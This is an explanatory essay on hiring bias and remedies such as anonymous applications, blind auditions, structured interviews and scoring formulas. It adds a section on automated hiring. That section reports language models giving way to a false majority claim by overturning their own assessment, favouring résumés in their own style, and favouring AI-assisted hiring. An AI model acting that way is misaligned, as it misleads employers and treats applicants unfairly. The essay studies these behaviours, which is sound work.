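A recruiter who can't see an applicant's name can't react to it, so anonymous applications should close the callback gaps that correspondence experiments find. They can't prevent discrimination at the interview, and they don't help an applicant who has little experience because earlier employers discriminated against her.

In France, anonymous résumés widened the gap in interview rates between minority and other candidates. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, evaluated a programme run by the public employment service, which invited firms with more than 50 employees to take part. Of these, 62% agreed. For each vacancy, the service randomly sent either ordinary résumés or résumés without the name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age and family details. The researchers classed candidates as minority if they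 were born abroad, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood. According to J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, the interview rate for minority candidates was 2.4 percentage points lower than for other candidates with ordinary résumés and 13 points lower with anonymous ones. The Connexion reports that minority candidates' chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22.

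Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the firms that volunteered had been more willing to interview minority candidates than the firms that refused, and anonymity prevented them from continuing to favour them. Second, the volunteering firms had given less weight to weaknesses such as an interrupted work history when the applicant came from a minority. This can be reasonable, because a gap is weaker evidence against someone whom employers reject for reasons other than ability.

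Suppose a recruiter normally deducts 6 points for a year out of work, but only 2 if the applicant is from a minority, and a fifth of the applicants with such a gap are from minorities. If she can't see which applicants are from minorities and deducts the average, everyone with a gap loses 5.2 points (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2). The minority applicants lose 3.2 points more than before, and the others lose 0.8 points less.

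Anonymous shortlisting has had better results where managers had no choice about using it. *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* (Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola, 2023) studied a pilot by the City of Helsinki, which selected 13 job titles for anonymous shortlisting in 2020. Overall, 4% of applicants with foreign-sounding names got an interview, compared with 8% of those with Finnish-sounding names. The pilot raised the chances of applicants with foreign-sounding names by about 5 percentage points relative to those with Finnish-sounding names, enough to close the gap. The gap in job offers closed too. The pilot had no clear effect on women's chances relative to men's.

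The pilot was small, though. It led to 62 recorded hires, and only about 7% of the city's applicants had foreign-sounding first names, so a few different appointments could have changed the result. The city also left out jobs that were hard to fill, such as nursing, where managers may have less freedom to discriminate.

A larger study in The Hague covered more than 7,000 job applications to the municipality. Radboud University's *More objective application procedures ensure greater equality in selection* reports that before the city introduced anonymous applications, applicants without a migration background were twice as likely as others to get an interview. Afterwards, they were 1 to 1.5 times as likely. *The effects of and support for anonymous job application procedures* adds that standard anonymous forms worked better than removing details by hand. Minority applicants also became more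 likely to be hired, but the increase was statistically significant only in the first of the two years. The study compared different years, so other changes at the municipality may have contributed to the results.

These results suggest that anonymity helps a group when evaluators would otherwise discriminate against it, and hurts the group when they would favour it. A voluntary scheme may therefore attract the wrong employers, because the firms that discriminate most have little reason to volunteer. When Helsinki made anonymity optional after the pilot, the managers who chose it were younger and more often male and Finnish-speaking than those who did not, though Kanninen and colleagues couldn't tell whether they were less inclined to discriminate.

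Hiding names could also remove useful information. Kanninen and colleagues found no sign that people hired in the pilot left sooner or earned less, but their estimates are imprecise. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) describes an experiment on papers submitted to an academic conference. Hiding the authors' names almost eliminated the gap in acceptance rates between students and senior researchers, without making reviewers worse at picking good papers. But those reviewers could read the work itself, while a recruiter sees only a summary of a candidate's work.

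Anonymity also affects who applies. In *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply*, Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026) used a simulated labour market and found that women were more willing to apply for a coding task when recruiters couldn't see their sex, while men were equally willing either way. But an anonymous rejection discouraged women and older people more than a non-anonymous one, because they couldn't attribute it to discrimination. The candidates hired anonymously were no less skilled than those hired non-anonymously. In Helsinki, announcing that applications would be anonymous attracted more women, but not more people with foreign-sounding names.

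### The orchestra screen

The best-known evidence for hiding candidates' identity comes from American orchestras, many of which began holding auditions behind a screen in the 1970s and 1980s. Some also laid a carpet so that the jury couldn't hear whether a candidate was wearing women's shoes. *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) uses audition records from eight orchestras to compare how the same musicians did with and without a screen. The table shows the share who advanced, or who won in the final round, with the number of attempts in brackets.

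| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, with no semifinal to follow | 28.6% (112) | 19.3% (93) | 20.2% (247) | 22.5% (187) |
| Semifinal | 38.5% (65) | 56.8% (44) | 36.8% (68) | 29.5% (44) |
| Final | 23.5% (17) | 8.7% (23) | 0% (12) | 13.3% (15) |

In the 1997 version of the paper, Goldin and Rouse wrote that the screen raised women's chances of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%, and their chances of winning the final severalfold. The first claim roughly matches the ratio of 28.6% to 19.3%. The second depends on very few people, since women won four of 17 finals behind a screen and two of 23 without one.

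After accounting for other differences between auditions, Goldin and Rouse estimated that the screen helped women relative to men by 11 percentage points in these preliminary rounds and 33 points in finals, but hurt them by about 24 points in semifinals. All three 95% confidence intervals include zero (about −2 to 24, −2 to 69 and −50 to 3), so by the usual standard chance could explain each result. When they combined all rounds at the three orchestras that changed their policy, the estimate was 4 points, which was also statistically insignificant. They suggest that juries without a screen may have deliberately advanced women in semifinals.

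*Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* argues that Goldin and Rouse's study contains no statistically significant evidence that blind auditions led orchestras to hire more women. According to The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman complained that he couldn't work out where the 50% figure came from. The article replies that noisy data don't prove the absence of an effect. Both points are fair. Goldin and Rouse warned of large standard errors and of the contrary result in semifinals, but many people who cited the study left out those warnings. Even a clear result might not apply to office jobs, because a jury behind a screen still hears the candidate do the work.

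### Whether evaluators will blind themselves

Few employers hide applicants' identities. In a survey of more than 800 human resources professionals, 81% had never worked for an organisation that did so. Fath, Larrick and Soll (2023), in *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring*, tested whether evaluators would do it voluntarily. They gave 798 people with hiring experience a checklist of facts about applicants for an imaginary vacancy. Most of the facts were useful, such as work experience, but two were potentially biasing, either race and gender or a name and a photograph.

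Participants chose to see a biasing item 32.9% of the time for themselves, but 21.4% of the time when deciding what another evaluator should see, as the bias blind spot would predict. They asked for names and photographs more than twice as often as for race and gender (37.3% against 17%), although a photograph usually reveals both. Participants chose biasing items 22.3% of the time when they had to tick what they wanted, compared with 32.1% when they had to tick what they didn't want. Either way, about nine in ten chose the useful facts.

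An employer could therefore ask managers which facts about an applicant a colleague should see, then have them tick the ones they want to see themselves. The experiment measured only these choices, not whether participants then judged applicants more fairly. It also did not settle which facts count as biasing. The researchers had classed the applicant's college as useful, but a separate group of people with hiring experience rated it slightly more biasing than useful.

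### Structured interviews and how well they predict

Structured interviews limit several of interviewers' errors. An interviewer who has to ask everyone the same questions can't give a favourite easier ones, and scoring each answer separately makes it harder for one charming reply to decide the result. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) re-examined how well such methods predict job performance and concluded that earlier reviews had overcorrected for the lack of performance ratings for people who weren't hired. The last column of the table converts their correlations into chances, assuming that both scores and performance follow a bell curve.

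| Selection method | Correlation with job performance | Chance that an above-average scorer is an above-average performer |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample test | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

Tossing a coin would give 50%. The best single method still makes many mistakes, but it beats chance by more than twice as much as an ordinary conversation does. These are averages, and a badly designed structured interview can do much worse.

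The choice of method also affects which groups get hired. Sackett and colleagues put the average gap between Black and white candidates at 0.79 standard deviations on cognitive ability tests and 0.23 in structured interviews. If an employer sets the cutoff so that 20% of white candidates pass, about 5% of Black candidates pass with the larger gap and about 14% with the smaller one.

First impressions and the contrast with the previous candidate can still bias a structured interview. Spacing interviews out would help more with the contrast.

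### Criteria, scores and comparisons

Fixing the criteria in advance stops evaluators from changing them to suit a favoured candidate, as it did in the police chief experiment. But evaluators can still apply a poor criterion consistently. The diploma rule in *Griggs*, for example, was fixed in advance but untested. *Making the Band* (White-Lewis, O'Meara and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of academic committees that associate excellent training with Ivy League universities, where some minorities are underrepresented.

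Recording scores before the discussion protects them from the bandwagon effect and preserves each evaluator's initial judgment. It doesn't reveal a hidden profile, which laboratory groups solved more often when they discussed facts before preferences. A committee could therefore collect scores privately, discuss what each member learned about each candidate, and then reveal the scores. This order draws on separate experiments, so a trial in real hiring would be a useful test of it.

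Comparing candidates side by side reduces stereotyping. Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman (2016) asked people to choose workers for a mathematical or a verbal task. As White-Lewis and colleagues recount, evaluators who saw one profile at a time favoured men for the first task and women for the second, even when the candidates had performed below par. Those who saw more than one profile showed no gender gap, and nearly all chose the best performer.

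The profiles in that experiment included a measure of past performance on the task, which made them easy to compare. Evaluators with only vague impressions to compare can still fall back on a stereotype. White-Lewis and colleagues also note that in most experiments on academic hiring, each evaluator saw a single CV, whereas virtually all real committees compare several, so employers may already have some of this benefit. They could extend it to interviews by comparing all the candidates' answers to one question before moving to the next, which would also make the previous interviewee less prominent.

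### Letting a formula combine the evidence

Once an employer has scored each candidate, it has to combine the scores. The hospital could decide in advance to weight its work test at 40%, the structured interview at 40% and relevant experience at 20%, with every score on the same scale.

| | Work test | Interview | Experience | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 80 | 60 | 50 | 66 |
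| Candidate B | 55 | 85 | 60 | 68 |
| Candidate C | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Candidate C's score is 0.4 × 70 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.2 × 70 = 70, the highest of the three. A committee might well prefer B, whose interview everyone remembers, or A if someone argues that the test matters most. Applying the same weights to everyone matters more than the exact weights. With equal weights, the order would still be C, B, A.

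*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Nathan Kuncel and colleagues, compared formulas with expert judgment as ways of combining evidence about applicants. The formulas' results correlated with later job performance at 0.44, compared with 0.28 for the experts' judgments, even though the experts knew the job and the organisation.

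Inconsistency alone could produce a loss of this size. Suppose an expert's overall judgement follows the formula but also varies for reasons unrelated to performance, such as mood or the previous candidate. If the formula correlates 0.44 with performance and the judgement correlates 0.64 with the formula, the judgement's correlation with performance is 0.44 × 0.64, or 0.28.

A formula prevents evaluators from changing the weights to suit a favourite and from letting a vivid detail dilute better evidence. It does not correct bias in the scores themselves. If interviewers score southerners 5 points too low and the interview counts for 40% of the total, southerners' totals will be 2 points too low.

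Employers often let managers overrule the formula. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant ahead of a green one. People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired before it. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had mostly made exceptions because they knew something useful that the test missed, their recruits should have stayed longer. Length of stay is only one measure of a good hire, though it is an important one in jobs with high turnover.

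### Why managers still prefer their own judgement

Scott Highhouse (2008), in *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection*, attributes managers' resistance to hiring tests to two beliefs: that near-perfect prediction is possible, and that experience makes people good at predicting performance. The first belief makes a test with a correlation of 0.4 with job performance look like a failure. A manager who holds both will assume that intuition can predict whatever the test misses, but much of that may depend on unforeseeable events, such as an illness or a new boss.

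Many managers also see no problem. In The Hague, only 7% of managers thought a migration background strongly influenced an applicant's chances, compared with 37% of applicants and 42% of the public. Fath and colleagues add that managers tend to resist policies that limit their freedom to decide.

The managers' best argument is that they know things a formula leaves out. The hospital's head of purchasing may know that its main supplier is about to go bankrupt, and that this year's recruit will need to find new suppliers quickly. A general study of purchasing coordinators couldn't account for that. A small employer may also hire too rarely to check whether its chosen weights predict anything.

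This is a good reason to consult managers, but a weaker reason to let them overrule the result. The head of purchasing can add "finding new suppliers" to the criteria before the interviews, and every candidate then gets a score for it. An employer can also allow exceptions but require managers to record each one with a reason, so that it can later check whether the managers' choices were better than the formula's.

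### Training evaluators

Training can change people's knowledge, expressed attitudes or behaviour, but changing one doesn't guarantee changing the others. Patrick Forscher and colleagues (2019) combined 492 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*. Many of the procedures changed scores on tests such as the Implicit Association Test, usually by a small amount. But those changes did not explain any changes in behaviour, so an employer can't assume that a course that improves test scores will improve hiring.

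Edward Chang and colleagues (2019) measured attitudes and behaviour in *The Mixed Effects of Online Diversity Training*, an experiment with 3,016 employees of a global company. A one-hour course increased support for women among employees who had been less supportive, but did not change those employees' behaviour. Behaviour changed only slightly, and only among groups who already strongly supported women.

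In a more recent trial, reported in *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring*, Arslan, Chang and colleagues randomly assigned managers at an engineering and telecommunications company to receive a link to a seven-minute video just before they chose whom to interview. In the video, two senior executives asked managers to judge skills, consider what perspectives their team lacked and try to bring in someone from an underrepresented background. The analysis covered 10,433 vacancies and included managers who never watched the video.

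| Chance that the manager chose | Change in shortlisting | Change in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| A woman | +3.0 points | not statistically significant |
| A candidate from another country | +2.7 points | +2.1 points |

The increase in hiring from other countries was 20%, a large effect for such a short video, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. A similar video about team effectiveness, which didn't mention diversity, had no significant effect compared with no video. For most outcomes, though, the difference between the two videos could also be due to chance.

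The trial shows that executives can influence whom managers hire, but not that managers became less biased. Arslan and colleagues acknowledge that managers may have given diversity more weight or simply done what senior leaders asked. The company wanted a more varied workforce, and by that standard the video worked. Finding out whether managers also judged individual candidates more accurately would require data on how the new recruits performed.

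## Which of these biases appear in automated hiring

Language models read applications and rate candidates, other software scores how applicants play online games, and voice agents conduct interviews. Some human biases recur in these systems, including stereotyping and going along with a majority opinion when given one. Just as people prefer candidates similar to themselves, language models prefer résumés written in their own style. Automation makes interviews more consistent, but when several employers use the same system, its errors can affect an applicant at each of them.

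### Stereotypes in matched résumés

Researchers test language models for stereotyping much as they test employers. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues turned each of 2,484 public résumés into twelve versions with the same qualifications, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six ethnic groups. Five older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

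The male and female versions differed in wording as well as in name. Men's résumés included adjectives such as "decisive" and women's included ones such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women this way. To separate the effects of name and wording, the researchers swapped the wording between the sexes on 300 résumés. The table shows how each change affected the estimated salary when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter.

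| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Wording typical of men |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not statistically significant) | +1.0% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% |

In the senior role, a male name raised the estimate significantly only for Llama, but the wording still affected the estimates of all four models tested (GPT-3.5 was no longer available). Hiding the names would therefore remove only part of the gap. The rest is harder to call bias, since some phrases, such as "business leader", could give an employer information about the candidate's work.

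Differences between ethnic groups depended much more on the model. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were statistically significant for GPT-3.5, but none for Llama. Each group's résumés also mentioned different associations and sometimes a language, so ethnicity alone may not explain these differences.

### Why the audits disagree

Other audits have found biases in different directions. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan found that three models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time, according to the University of Washington. An and colleagues (2025) had models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score about 361,000 résumés, and the models gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. When Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models realistic details about the employer, interview rates favoured Black and female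 candidates by up to 12 percentage points, according to Keita and colleagues.

These studies tested different kinds of system. Wilson and Caliskan used embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers, and ranked résumés by how closely their numbers matched those of the job description. GPT-4o is a chat model. After it had learned from raw text, its developers trained it further, partly to make its answers more acceptable. This further training, called post-training, can introduce or reverse a bias.

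*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models released in 2025 or later with the same models before post-training. Each model chose which of two applicants to call back for a vacancy. Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants whose skills and experience matched the job, but also 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. Eight of the ten models shifted against older applicants.

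Bias can also depend on the text around the résumé, such as the job advertisement. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, to rate how well various jobs suited a candidate. Female candidates scored lower when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and words such as "collaborative" partly reversed the penalty. This resembles the "lack of fit" between stereotypes of women and stereotypes of jobs. However, the job titles changed along with the wording, and the profiles stated the candidate's sex, which is a stronger cue than a name.

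Audits also measure different things. The 85% figure measures how often models favoured white-associated names, not how strongly. A model that added a hundredth of a point to every white candidate's score would favour white candidates in every comparison of identical résumés, but would rarely change a shortlist drawn from résumés that differed. An employer can learn little from an audit of a different model and prompt, and would need to test its own system as it uses it.

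### Deferring to a majority

Koo and co-authors included a test of the bandwagon effect in their 2023 benchmark of cognitive biases in language models used as evaluators. Later studies use similar tests. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), the model reads two answers to a question, then a statement that 90% of people believe one of them is better.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested models by falsely telling them that most people favoured an incorrect answer. Models that write out their reasoning before answering tended to be more vulnerable than others, and even the strongest of them, DeepSeek-R1, became much less accurate. It often began its reasoning with an independent assessment, then considered the majority's opinion and changed the assessment to match.

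A model has no colleagues to please, so this is closer to informational influence than to a wish to fit in. Following a real majority can be sensible, but these models gave weight to a claim that nobody had supported. None of these tests involved job candidates, but a recruiter's note that "everyone loved her" might have a similar effect on a model that reads the whole file. An employer can avoid the risk by leaving other evaluators' opinions out of the material the model reads.

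Asking several models to vote may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related in meaning. On one set of questions, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so the extra votes added little information. By the formula for averaging a committee's scores, nine evaluators whose errors correlate at about 0.44 are only as reliable as two whose errors are independent.

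### A preference for the model's own style

Language models often favour résumés they have written themselves, much as the interviewers Rivera studied favoured candidates with hobbies like their own. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written by people before generative AI was common and had models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 produce their own versions. The models then evaluated the résumés. After accounting for content quality, the researchers measured a bias of 67–82% against the human-written versions in the major models.

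Preferences between models were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own résumés over Llama 3.3's, but GPT-4o did not consistently prefer its own to those of other models.

Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. For example, if an applicant with a human-written résumé had a 10% chance, one who used the employer's model would have a 12.3–16% chance. An audit that compares only men with women, or one ethnic group with another, could miss this bias completely.

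The researchers reduced the bias against human-written résumés by telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or by combining its vote with those of smaller models that are worse at recognising their own text. These measures removed between 17% and 63% of the bias, depending on the model.

### Whether a model's reasons reveal the influence of a name

People often look for bias in their own thoughts and find none. A model's written reasons may be an equally poor guide to its biases, though the evidence is indirect. Keita and colleagues also asked each model for a short recommendation and counted the adjectives that described warmth or assertiveness. Changing only the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect in just one of 16 tests, where the male version received fewer assertive adjectives. Checking Llama's recommendations for such differences would have revealed no clear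 sign of the preference for men in its salary estimates.

The models wrote these recommendations separately and did not have to explain the salaries, so the experiment doesn't show what explanation a model would give if asked. The models tested in *BiasLab* (2026) uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring, which is another reason for caution about models' opinions of their own work.

However, an employer can submit the same file to a model twice under different names, and if the model starts afresh each time, the first answer can't affect the second. An interviewer can't be tested this way, so the influence of a name is easier to detect in a model than in a person. The test doesn't help when the system never sees a name.

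### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

A system that knows nothing about applicants' race can still recommend one group much less often than another. A markedly lower selection rate for one group, whatever the intention behind it, is called adverse impact. American regulators look for it with the *four-fifths rule*, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group:

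impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the difference is also statistically significant. The result can depend on whether one looks at each job separately. Suppose a system assesses 100 northerners and 100 southerners for each of two jobs.

| | Northerners recommended | Southerners recommended | Impact ratio for the less-selected group |
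|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80% | 50% | 0.625 |
| Finance job | 50% | 80% | 0.625 |
| Both jobs pooled | 65% | 65% | 1 |

Southerners fare badly in the first job and northerners in the second, but the pooled figures suggest perfect equality. The standard test of significance for either job gives:

z = (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ √(0.65 × 0.35 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 4.4

This is well above the usual threshold of 1.96. With only ten applicants in each group, z would be about 1.4, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

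Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found such a hidden disparity in real data. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the applicants had played one company's online games, made by pymetrics to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees from that of random people in its database. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants, and employers typically rejected the rest.

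| Applicants' stated race | Recommended overall | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |

In the pooled figures, Black applicants' selection rate is 90% of the white rate, above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had reported a similar result. Bommasani and colleagues found the adverse impact when they examined each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, and corrected for the number of tests. If Black and Asian applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have advanced. Only 1.75%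 of positions had an adverse impact on women.

The games contained no overt information about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. The gaps may arise because a model trained to recognise people who resemble current employees also picks up differences unrelated to doing the job well. The diploma rule in *Griggs* is a similar case. But the gaps alone don't prove that the models misjudged anyone, because the researchers had no data on how applicants would have performed.

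Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes the study as showing that these tools "increase racial bias". The study cannot show an increase, since no human evaluators assessed the same applicants for comparison.

### Rejection by the same system everywhere

An applicant whom one recruiter misjudges may do better with another, but employers that use the same vendor may all assess the applicant in much the same way. Applicants to pymetrics' clients could take its games only once every 330 days, so if someone applied to several clients in that time, each employer's model would score the same gameplay. Forty-two of the models were themselves shared by more than one employer.

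Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently turned down 41.8% of applicants, the overall average, only about 3% would have been turned down all four times (0.418⁴). Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were turned down every time, compared with about 0.02% by the same rough calculation. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so 4% is about 21 people. Repeated rejections were also significantly more common than predicted by the researchers' own baseline, which uses the rejection rates of the positions people actually applied to.

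Some repeated rejection is reasonable, because a weak applicant should fail more often than a strong one. To check whether the pattern is typical of hiring in general, Bommasani and colleagues looked at Kline and colleagues' experiment with fictitious applications to large American companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as they would be if employers decided independently. But Kline and colleagues had designed their applications to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the repeated rejection at pymetrics' clients came from sharing a vendor and how much came from real differences between applicants.

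The researchers also calculated how 939 applicants would have fared with 495 of the models. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But applicants would have had to apply to about 25 positions similar to those they had chosen to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Employers that buy different language models may still reject the same applicants. Bone and colleagues found that post-training raised the share of applicants whom all ten models rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%. Part of this agreement came from the models assessing skills and experience better. But the share rejected by all ten ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% between demographic groups, mainly because of the bias against older applicants.

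### People who follow biased recommendations

Many employers leave the final choice to a person, who could in principle correct the system's errors. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people do this with 528 Americans recruited online. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates for interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates therefore had to favour one group by two to one.

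They first chose without help, then with recommendations that the researchers had made up and attributed to an AI system. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | How often participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | one from each group | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 74% | 75% |
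| Moderately favoured the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Always favoured the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor followed them to some extent. This resembles the bandwagon effect in a committee where the same member always speaks first. Participants who took an Implicit Association Test beforehand seemed to rely less on stereotypes, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

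Participants in the experiment lost nothing by accepting the system's recommendation, because the four candidates were equally good and there was no other way to choose between them. People may depart from recommendations more often when candidates clearly differ. The participants also weren't professional recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues cite research by Fabris and colleagues (2026) in which applicants whom a system had ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18–31% of the time when there were fewer applications to read. They also cite Bursell and Roumbanis (2024), who found more discrimination when people used algorithmic recommendations than when they judged alone.

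### Human and AI interviewers compared

The best direct comparison of people and AI in real hiring tests them as interviewers. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The main results compare the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or to the AI (*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, 2026). Both followed the same interview guide and could adapt their follow-up questions. A human recruiter always reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

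In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent received offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those interviewed by people, a 12% increase. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. About 60% of the company's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to be worse. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to be there a month later. If recruiters had only become more lenient, one would expect the additional recruits to leave sooner.

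In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the people hired were no less productive, and attribute the gains to more consistent interviews. When many recruiters each ask questions in their own way, they add noise to what the company learns about applicants. The voice agent reduced this noise while still responding to individual answers.

AI interviewing may also have reduced bias. In a survey, 3.30% of applicants interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by people. The survey measured how applicants felt they had been treated, so it does not show whether offers to men and women became fairer. The voice agent had technical problems in 7% of interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

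People still made the decisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI would judge candidates better than recruiters do. Recruiters who review AI interviews one after another can still be biased by comparing each candidate with the last. A system that scores each application separately doesn't make that comparison, but order can matter again when it compares candidates side by side, so Bone and colleagues tested each pair of applicants in both orders.

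## What standard automated hiring should meet

Suppose a vendor offers the hospital software that reads all 140 applications and picks eight people to interview. The hospital can test the software as often as it likes, but it first has to decide what result would be good enough. Some people think the software only needs to be no worse than the recruiter it replaces. Others want a stricter standard for software because many employers may use the same product. Still others want the same standard for people and machines. Many personnel psychologists would first ask of any selection method, human or automated, whether it predicts job performance.

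### No worse than the recruiter

In a 2018 Harvard Business Review article, *Want Less-Biased Decisions? Use Algorithms*, Alex Miller argued that algorithms should be compared with people. In his view, critics tend to compare them with perfection, when the real alternative is a biased person. An employer that rejects an imperfect system still relies on recruiters, whose errors also deprive applicants of jobs.

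This standard requires a human baseline, which is a measure of how well the people whom an automated system replaces or assists perform, including their errors. It is difficult to decide which people to measure. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, a Black name lowered an applicant's chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the gap varied widely between companies. A system with a gap of 2 points everywhere would be slightly better than that average. It would remove two-thirds of the discrimination at a company with a 6-point gap, but would introduce discrimination at a company that had treated Black and white names alike. An employer therefore needs a baseline for its own recruiters, and few employers have one.

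Comparing software with recruiters also sets the lowest bar for the worst employers. If a company's managers reject nearly all older applicants, software that rejects most of them would be an improvement, but those applicants would still have good reason to complain. The comparison can help an employer decide whether to switch from people to software, but it can't show that either is acceptable.

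### A system that beats recruiters on one test and fails another

Suppose 1,000 northerners and 1,000 southerners apply to the hospital over several years, and 200 people in each group could do the job well. (In practice nobody would know that number.) The recruiters shortlist 50% of the capable northerners and 44% of the capable southerners, and the rates differ only because of how the recruiters react to southern names. They also shortlist 10% of the people who couldn't do the job.

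The software isn't given applicants' names. It shortlists 70% of the capable northerners, 56% of the capable southerners and only 5% of the others. But it gives credit for a certificate that only northern colleges award and that is irrelevant to the work.

| | Recruiters | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a southern name on a capable applicant's chance | −6 points | 0 |
| Share of the shortlist that could do the job well | 54% | 76% |
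| Capable northerners shortlisted | 50% | 70% |
| Capable southerners shortlisted | 44% | 56% |
| Gap between equally capable groups | 6 points | 14 points |
| Capable southerner's chance of at least one interview at four hospitals | 90% | 56% |

Unlike the recruiters, the software passes the irrelevant-fact test on names, and it predicts performance better than they do. It does worse on the equal-treatment test, because the gap between equally capable northerners and southerners is more than twice as large as it was under the recruiters. An auditor who applied only the four-fifths rule would find nothing wrong, since the software shortlists 15.2% of all southerners and 18% of all northerners, a ratio of 0.84, which is above the 0.8 threshold.

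A capable southerner who applies only to this hospital is better off with the software. The last row shows her chances if she applies to four hospitals. If each has its own recruiter and they judge independently, the chance that all four reject her is 0.56⁴, or about 10%, so she has about a 90% chance of at least one interview. If all four use the same software with the same settings, they all make the same decision, and her chance of an interview stays at 56%.

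As a third option, the hospital could tell the vendor to ignore the certificate, which would help southerners and make the predictions more accurate. An employer that stopped testing once the software had beaten its recruiters would not have found this out.

### Errors that repeat across employers

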